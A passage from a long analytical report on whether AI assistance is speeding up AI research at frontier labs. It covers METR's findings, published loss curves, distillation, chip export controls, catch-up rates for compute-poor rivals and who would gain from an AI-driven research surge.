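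METR's finding on training compute doesn't contradict this, because research compute is a different quantity. However, METR also saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to buy or reassign more of it. He also cites staff comments in METR's assessment, including one from a researcher who is now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

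Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, covers the weak points he himself names. The most important is the assumption that Anthropic can buy as many chips as it wants at the same price. It may have to pay more for them or take them away from training and paying customers. AI's share of the credit would then be larger, because the company would add less compute. But Tadepalli finds that this share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rises about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles.

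That 80% appears to be AI's share of the combined effect of AI and compute. If other causes still supply a fifth of the acceleration, AI's share of the total would be about 64%. A steeper rise in cost would increase AI's share. But if labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than in Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli's figure stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

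Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute to research. AI would get 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since he thinks AI companies reconsider every month how to divide their compute. A chip shortage seems a better reason to doubt him than slow management, because Anthropic paid heavily for short-term compute during the same period.

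The weights in the formula could also be wrong. If labour had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.55, AI's share of the total acceleration would be 72%. Tadepalli thinks a weight that high is implausible because Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's weight should be below 0.5, and AI's share would fall below 40%.

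A bigger gap in the argument is that Tadepalli infers the increase in Anthropic's research compute from what a sensible company would do. Research compute could explain part of an acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before, and public spending figures don't settle whether it did. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, as You found, but it was also growing quickly during METR's baseline period.

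On what Tadepalli considers a charitable reading of the 80%, METR may also have meant to give AI credit for the extra chips, reasoning that they were worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive. The figure would then be reasonable for estimating how fast Anthropic would be progressing if its researchers had no AI help, but wrong for predicting what happens when the supply of chips stops growing. With research compute fixed, the same AI help would speed up progress by only about 36%, compared with 74% when compute grows to match.

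### What Anthropic measures itself

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

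This is a remarkable rise in six months, but it doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the work Claude now leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so the staff would finish everything 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if much of Claude's work is experiments that nobody would previously have thought worth doing.

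The measure of compute allocation could help test Tadepalli's argument, but Anthropic describes what it published as a snapshot, which can't show whether research compute grew faster after AI became more useful. A monthly series going back to early 2025 would be more informative.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

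### The loss curves

The loss figures that OpenAI published on 22 November are a different kind of evidence. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He wants companies to use loss to agree on common limits to AI progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures. The right-hand column below converts each loss into the probability that a model would have to give the correct next token, if it were equally confident every time:

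| Model or level | Loss | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

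The sevenfold figure is striking partly because the earlier trend is so flat. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but nearly all of the gain came after pretraining. A return to serious work on pretraining would therefore look like a huge acceleration even if OpenAI's researchers had no help from AI.

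gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes this case in more detail. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had saved up, and then used spare compute for larger runs. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

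gw thinks METR should have treated this as the explanation to beat, which seems right. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, an average of about 0.04 a year. That is about twice METR's earlier rate rather than seven times. The average is a fairer comparison if the recent gains really did come from stored-up work, though it would hide any acceleration that AI has caused in the last few months.

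The measurements are also open to doubt. The held-out text is all OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI admits that there isn't much of it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that was in 2024, so the change can't by itself explain a bend in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data might explain some of the bend, because a model trained on more code would improve faster on this test than on ordinary prose.

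OpenAI did not say how much compute each model took. Raschka welcomed the data but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

Even converting loss into effective compute requires a guess about the floor of the scaling curve. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take 37 times the effective compute if the floor were zero and about 9,000 times if it were 0.5. So the same fall could represent moderate or enormous progress in algorithms and compute together.

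Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Like OpenAI's, it falls over time and leaves out reinforcement learning, which may account for much of Anthropic's recent progress. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he is less satisfied with it as a basis for limits. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned, among other things, that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

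### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to additional compute and organizational investment.

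Google's experience is a useful check on estimates based on the amount of code AI writes. Google had excellent researchers and plenty of chips, and AI was writing most of its code, yet its models were not improving noticeably faster. Its AI may have been less useful for research than Anthropic's, or writing code may not have been what limited its progress. AI may also have helped somewhat while Google's research problems got harder, which would leave its overall pace unchanged.

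A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to if he meant only that AI helps to build its successors, because AI could do a lot of that work without progress speeding up. The situation may also have changed in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have given a more enthusiastic account than the company's report.

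Google's index and Anthropic's AECI are different measures, so the two companies' trends are hard to compare. But Google's report is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling is typical of the industry.

### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining one

A feedback loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself. Suppose each point of progress improves AI enough to bring half a point of extra progress. That half-point brings another quarter-point, which brings an eighth, and so on, so the total approaches two points. If the company keeps expanding its staff and compute at the usual rate, progress will rise to twice its old pace and stay there. The pace will keep rising only if each point brings at least one more.

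A feedback loop at half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration could therefore have produced the doubling METR found. If AI caused only part of the doubling, the loop could be weaker still. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a feedback strength of 0.6, based on their figure of 9% more research productivity per index point, which would eventually make the pace 2.5 times what it was. This simple model assumes that the strength of the feedback stays constant, but it might change as AI takes over more kinds of research.

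According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's progress in the public data since late 2025 appears to follow a roughly straight line that is steeper than before. A self-sustaining loop should eventually make the line curve upwards. But the scores are sparse and noisy, and a year may be too short for a curve to show, especially when each new model takes months to train.

Mowshowitz is more worried. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. He also cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR's interviews somewhat support the direction of these forecasts, since staff described early signs of AI working more autonomously on parts of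 model training.

Todd's extrapolation is about who does the research, but a self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much faster the research goes without more people or chips. Anthropic was adding both during the year METR studied.

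## Whether a rival with fewer chips can keep up

While METR was studying it, Anthropic could afford both more people and more chips, but many of its rivals can't. Epoch AI calls a laboratory "compute-poor" if it has around a tenth of the compute of those at the frontier. Today that describes many Chinese laboratories and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A compute-poor laboratory has three ways to make up the difference: invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

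Better algorithms help a rival with fewer chips compete only if they help it more than they help the leaders, because a gain that everyone shares does not narrow the gap.

### Inventing and copying methods

A small laboratory has some reasons to be more inventive. It badly needs to save compute, and it loses much less when an unusual design fails than a company with far larger training runs would. The analyst Graylin told DW that US chip restrictions had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient".

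Epoch AI thinks laboratories with less compute probably find new methods more slowly than the leaders. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods improve larger models more. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory known for its efficient models.

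A laboratory that copies a rival's method can skip much of the research. It can hire people who know the method, piece it together from public information, or start looking for it once the rival has shown that it's possible. But it still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader improves in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

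The leaders can copy too, especially from laboratories that publish their methods and models. A Chinese commentary quoted by Asia Times says that Inkling, the first model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, uses DeepSeek's architecture and was trained on data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the most promising of the three routes. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Distillation originally meant training a smaller model on all the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to possible next tokens. A rival company usually sees only the finished text, but that is still very useful.

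Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens.

How much a model retains depends on its size and on the test. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions:

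| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model still does well on MATH but scores less than half as high as R1 on GPQA Diamond, so judging by MATH alone would greatly overestimate what distillation can do. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. A developer that wants strong reasoning will probably also need its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

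CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out two further advantages of distillation for Chinese developers. The stronger model's owner supplies the compute that generates the training data, so the developer can use its own chips for other work. And once one Chinese company has used that data to improve an open model, others can distill from it.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an Anthropic model, while continuing to support open-weight models in general. China's commerce ministry replied that such accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the accusation is true, Moonshot's success depends partly on continued access to American models, which their owners could restrict.

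### What DeepSeek achieved

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts. Investors feared that a laboratory with few chips had made American spending on data centres unnecessary.

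The fear came largely from DeepSeek's report that training V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the US export controls of October 2022. The H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but had slower connections between chips.

Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only the final, successful run. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the compute for serving users. It also excludes the later reinforcement learning that produced R1, and the price of the chips. As an illustration, if the final run used a tenth of DeepSeek's research and development compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about $56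 million. Comparing $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget is therefore misleading.

V3 was still impressively efficient, for several reasons:

- **Mixture of experts.** V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.
- **Multi-head latent attention (MLA).** A transformer stores information about every earlier token in the text. MLA compresses this information, so the model needs less memory for long texts.
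- **Low-precision arithmetic.** DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take less time to process and move between chips than the usual 16-bit ones.

DeepSeek developed a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. GRPO uses less compute than the usual method, which also trains a second network to predict how well the model will do.

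Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek got close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied in January 2025 that this was roughly what the trend predicted. He thought training costs for a given ability were falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the best American models by about another factor of two. He therefore considered it normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. He said DeepSeek had matched American models 7 to 10 months older.

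Amodei concluded that export controls mattered more than ever. He argued that companies use efficiency gains to train better models, so DeepSeek would do even more with additional chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all people to require millions of chips, and thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so it had an interest in this policy. But he is right that a laboratory that uses each chip well gains more from having extra ones.

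### Chinese laboratories in late 2026

DeepSeek no longer seems to be China's clear leader. It released V4 in April 2026, and Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates* reports that the model runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This suggests that DeepSeek can serve a model without Nvidia, but it doesn't establish that Huawei's chips are good enough to train a frontier model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, attracted more attention. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and cites analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Moonshot claimed that K3 performed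 comparably to the best American models.

K3 did less well in government tests. The British and American AI institutes examined its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). This is a reason to distrust a developer's own choice of benchmarks, although cyberattack is only one kind of ability and a developer may not have trained for it.

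In September 2026, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* described China as closing the technology gap. Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu AI, had said earlier that the gap might be widening. The gap stayed fairly constant on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at least up to April. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to a gap in total compute that also changed little.

### How quickly old abilities get cheaper

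A laboratory with fewer chips can follow the leader with a delay if the compute needed to reach a given ability falls quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

MIRI estimated how fast a given level of AI capability becomes achievable with less training compute. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least training compute with which any model had reached that score. The rate at which this minimum falls is called the catch-up rate. Across the scores, the weighted average was an almost 60-fold reduction a year, and the median was 16-fold.

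The individual results range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which is a reason to be cautious about the average. One critic objected that the estimate was largely the result of two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. If the first model to reach a score uses compute inefficiently, the next model of ordinary efficiency looks like a breakthrough. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later and, by outside estimates, used much less compute.

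The objection was mostly wrong. Without the two models, the average falls only to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result. But newer models may also look better because their developers trained them for the benchmarks, or because they do more reasoning before answering, which uses inference compute that the estimate doesn't count. After allowing for such problems, the analysis's final estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

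A comparison of two Alibaba models supports a high rate of progress in training efficiency. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

### Catching up without overtaking

If the gap in compute and the catch-up rate both stay constant, the delay before a smaller laboratory can match an old result is

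delay in years = ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly catch-up rate)

This leaves out the time it takes to train the model:

| Yearly catch-up rate | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a hundredth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 25 months | 50 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

The two higher rates are consistent with Amodei's figure of 7 to 10 months for DeepSeek and with Epoch AI's judgement that frontier abilities become widely available in less than a year.

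The delay in this formula never reaches zero, however fast algorithms improve. Suppose a smaller laboratory needs ten months to match the leader's January model. By November the leader has the newer methods too, and still has ten times the compute, so it can train a better model. The smaller laboratory stays ten months behind as long as the compute ratio and the rate of algorithmic improvement stay the same.

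The catch-up rate also includes gains that only followers can get, such as those from distillation. To overtake the leader with a tenth of the compute, a laboratory would need a method that cut compute requirements more than tenfold, and would have to keep it secret.

### When small developers converge with large ones

A constant delay might matter less as models improve, because last year's model could eventually be good enough for almost everything. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on how people measure ability.

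The paper compares a leading developer, which keeps increasing its spending on compute, with a small one whose budget is fixed. Both benefit from better chips and better algorithms, so both have growing effective compute, but the leader's grows faster. Let P(C) be a model's performance at effective compute C, and let the two developers start at C₀. If effective compute multiplies by a each year for the small developer and by a larger factor b for the leader, the gap after t years is

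P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap eventually shrinks to zero and "mighty" if it doesn't. The names allude to the biblical line about the meek inheriting the earth.

Any measure with a maximum is meek. On a test scored from 0% to 100%, for example, the leader gets near the top first and then has no room to pull away. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), provided its growth is reasonably regular. That is extremely slow, since going from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations raises log(log C) only from about 1.4 to 1.7. The leader will therefore almost always keep an advantage on a measure with no maximum.

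The same model can look meek on one measure and mighty on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. On a standard scaling curve, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. In the invented example below, both developers start with a 20% error rate per step. Effective compute grows tenfold a year for the small developer and fortyfold for the leader:

| Years | Steps done correctly: small developer | Steps done correctly: leader | Longest task at 50% success: small developer | Longest task at 50% success: leader |
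| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| 2 | 90.2% | 93.6% | 7 steps | 10 steps |
| 5 | 96.6% | 98.8% | 20 steps | 59 steps |
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 120 steps | about 1,000 steps |

After ten years, the leader's model would be able to do tasks more than eight times as long as the rival's model could. This would matter to someone who wants to hand over a whole project, but someone who checks every step would hardly notice the difference. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can do.

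Chess is an example of convergence. Beating Garry Kasparov once took a special-purpose supercomputer, but now a cheap smartphone can beat a world champion, and a stronger engine adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. Some dangerous abilities may work the same way. If a model can already guide a novice through making a weapon, a better one may add little harm, and many small developers could eventually build a model that can do this.

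These results describe the long run, but the gap can widen first. In the table, the difference in correct steps grows from zero to more than 3 percentage points before it shrinks. The framework also doesn't cover contests where only rank counts, such as a contract that goes entirely to the company with the best model, however small its lead.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's compute only delays it on abilities measured on a scale with a maximum, but could preserve a lasting gap on abilities whose scale has no maximum. A new US rule has begun to test how long the delay might be.

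Earlier controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which responded by renting them in other countries. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers this remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an overseas data centre now needs a licence to use advanced US chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

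The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. With that many chips, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take a little over a year. A company can't easily avoid the limit by splitting its work between sites, because linked data centres count as one under the rule.

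The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Its limit on remote access doesn't apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

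The first effects came within days. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, Tencent expected a delay to its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba turned to its own chips, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in South-East Asia that they couldn't deliver servers already on order (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

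Moonshot had been planning to use more compute. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's next model would be significantly larger than K3.

A shortage of chips could also lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases, which would leave it further behind on average even if each new model were as competitive as before. If each model is six months behind the leader when it comes out, Moonshot would be 6 to 12 months behind with a release every six months, or 9 on average. With a release every year, it would be 6 to 18 months behind, or 12 on average. Having less compute would probably also make each model weaker.

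Chinese companies also lack large linked systems. A very large model has to be spread over many chips, which constantly exchange data while it runs. At half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory. A standard server with eight H100s has only 0.64 terabytes, while Nvidia's racks of 72 tightly linked Blackwell chips have more than 13. A company without such racks can split a model across ordinary servers, as DeepSeek already does, but the slower connections between them make this harder and less efficient as models grow. Huawei makes its own large linked systems, but it is unclear how soon it can produce enough.

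Smuggling could weaken the controls considerably. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts, though the chips in China are divided among many companies. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it ships them, so the gap suggests that servers reach China through other countries. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000–450,000 each, which suggests they are AI systems.

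Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule is only a few weeks old, so models already in training may show little effect. A better test will be whether Chinese models fall further behind American ones during 2027.

### Secret methods

Most of these estimates come from a period when the leading companies sold access to most of their best models, though they kept their methods secret. If these companies become more secretive, smaller laboratories could fall further behind.

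Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping methods secret would slow small developers down. Their long-run result still holds if some progress spreads through the whole field, but it could take much longer to appear. In the simple formula above, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute is 10 months behind at a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year. If secrecy cut the rate to 4-fold, the lag would be 20 months, and at 1.5-fold it would be more than five and a half years.

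Secrecy about methods doesn't prevent distillation, because a company has to show its model's answers to customers. To stop it, the company would have to detect and block rivals, or limit its strongest models to selected customers or its own staff. Limiting access would reduce its revenue, but it could still use those models for research.

Chinese laboratories have so far published many of their methods and models, partly because, as Graylin told DW, developers around the world then test and improve them. If the laboratories keep publishing while American companies share less, the American companies will be able to copy the next advance like DeepSeek's MLA or GRPO within months and run it on far more chips. However, Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

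## Who would gain if AI-run research surged

According to the third position, a surge of progress from AI-run research would mainly benefit whoever controls the compute. A better algorithm is useful only when someone runs it, and the company with the most chips can run it the most.

### Counting AI workers

The number of AI workers a company can run is

AI workers = inference compute / compute needed per worker

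Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 generated around 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. The estimate is based on ChatGPT's message counts and OpenAI's computing power at the time. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 480,000 of them to run models.

The compute needed per worker is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, its output matched that of only 2.4–24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

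The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. But the leading laboratories had only about 10,000 employees between them, so if AI could do all their research, even the low end of the range would be equivalent to 40 times that many workers.

The ratio of two companies' AI workforces is less uncertain than the size of either one. If both companies run equally good models, each AI worker takes the same compute to run, so the ratio of their workforces equals the ratio of their inference compute. A method that halves the compute per worker at both companies doubles both workforces and leaves the ratio unchanged.

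### A shared discovery and a secret one

Suppose company A has 5 million chips and company B has 1 million, roughly what Google owned and Anthropic used at the end of 2025. AI researchers then discover a method that lets each chip do ten times as much work. The table counts each company's compute in chips running the old method:

| Who has the new method | Company A | Company B | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
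| Nobody | 5 million | 1 million | A leads 5 to 1 | 4 million |
| Both companies | 50 million | 10 million | A leads 5 to 1 | 40 million |
| Only B | 5 million | 10 million | B leads 2 to 1 | 5 million |

B overtakes A only if it keeps the method secret, and it stays ahead only while its exclusive advantage exceeds A's fivefold advantage in chips. If A finds its own method that triples its output, B's exclusive advantage falls to about 3.3 times, and A leads again.

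The number of chips a company owns can be a misleading guide to how much AI research it can run, because it may use most of them for other things. Epoch AI reports that Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Suppose company A owns 5 million chips and gives a tenth of them to AI researchers, while company B owns 1 million and gives them half. Each would have 500,000 chips for research. A could move more chips to research, but it would lose the revenue they were earning.

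A head start also matters more during a surge. If algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, B has to stay more than eight months ahead of A to make up for having a fifth of the chips. If they become a thousand times as efficient every year, a lead of just under three months is enough. So a surge could help a small company with secret algorithms more than it helps the largest owner of chips. But A can put five times as many AI researchers to work, so B might struggle to keep even a three-month lead.

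B might also get more chips. As long as its method stays secret, a chip does ten times as much work for B as for A, so B can afford to pay more for each chip. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that a company with far better algorithms might attract enough investment to buy up most of the world's AI compute. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 was a small step of this kind.

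*Capital and industry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the big companies would scale up a small innovator's method before the innovator could build comparable compute. A single five-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing hardware. Rivals have usually needed only months to copy a method, and few companies could build such a campus that quickly. B's best chance would be to rent chips that are already running, if their owners allow it.

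### How a lead could compound

Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that individual AI companies already have a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to build still better models. This loop could speed up AI progress without having much effect on GDP. In principle, it could sustain itself without any new algorithms, but a 1% gain in capability would have to bring in enough money to buy the compute and data for a further gain of more than 1%.

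This condition assumes that the company can grow without driving up the price of chips. But the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold yearly growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

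AI could also increase the supply of compute. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops and estimate how far each could go before it reached physical limits. The last column is my inference from how each loop works:

| Loop | What AI improves | Room for growth in effective compute | Who would gain first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using models | About 10¹³-fold | Companies that already have chips |
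| Chip technology | The design of chips and the machines that make them | About 200-fold with today's technology, over a millionfold near a physical limit | Chip designers, manufacturers and their preferred customers |
| Chip production | The number of chips that AI and robots can build | About 300,000-fold on Earth, and a further billionfold in space | Owners of factories, land and energy |

The physical limit in the second row is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, and the limit would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹. The chip production estimate assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity grows a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, while solar power increases the total 3,000-fold. These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts, because they leave out laws, costs and diminishing returns.

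The software loop best fits the third position. A company can install a better algorithm on its existing chips almost at once, but better chips make the old ones less valuable. If a new chip did the work of ten old ones, B could match A's 5 million chips by buying 400,000. A would try to buy them too, and the designer and manufacturer would have a lot of influence over who got them first. Google has an advantage here because it designs its own chips. In the production loop, a country with plenty of energy and factories might do very well even if it had discovered none of the algorithms.

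Leads can also grow without AI improving itself, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. It models two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, copying and slow investment let the follower catch up, while in others a modest lead grew into lasting dominance.

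The routes to dominance were an AI-driven surge of progress, data from widespread use of AI, and profits that paid for more hardware. The follower could delay or prevent dominance through the last two routes, which were slower, if it acted early, but a self-reinforcing surge in AI ability was generally hard to stop once under way. Sytsma assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and works reliably, so the results show what could happen in such a world rather than how likely it is.

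### A century of progress in ten years

Control of the surge would matter far more if it spread from AI to the rest of science. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how fast the research done by AI is growing, measured by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. By their figures, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If developers used both gains to run more copies, AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4%.

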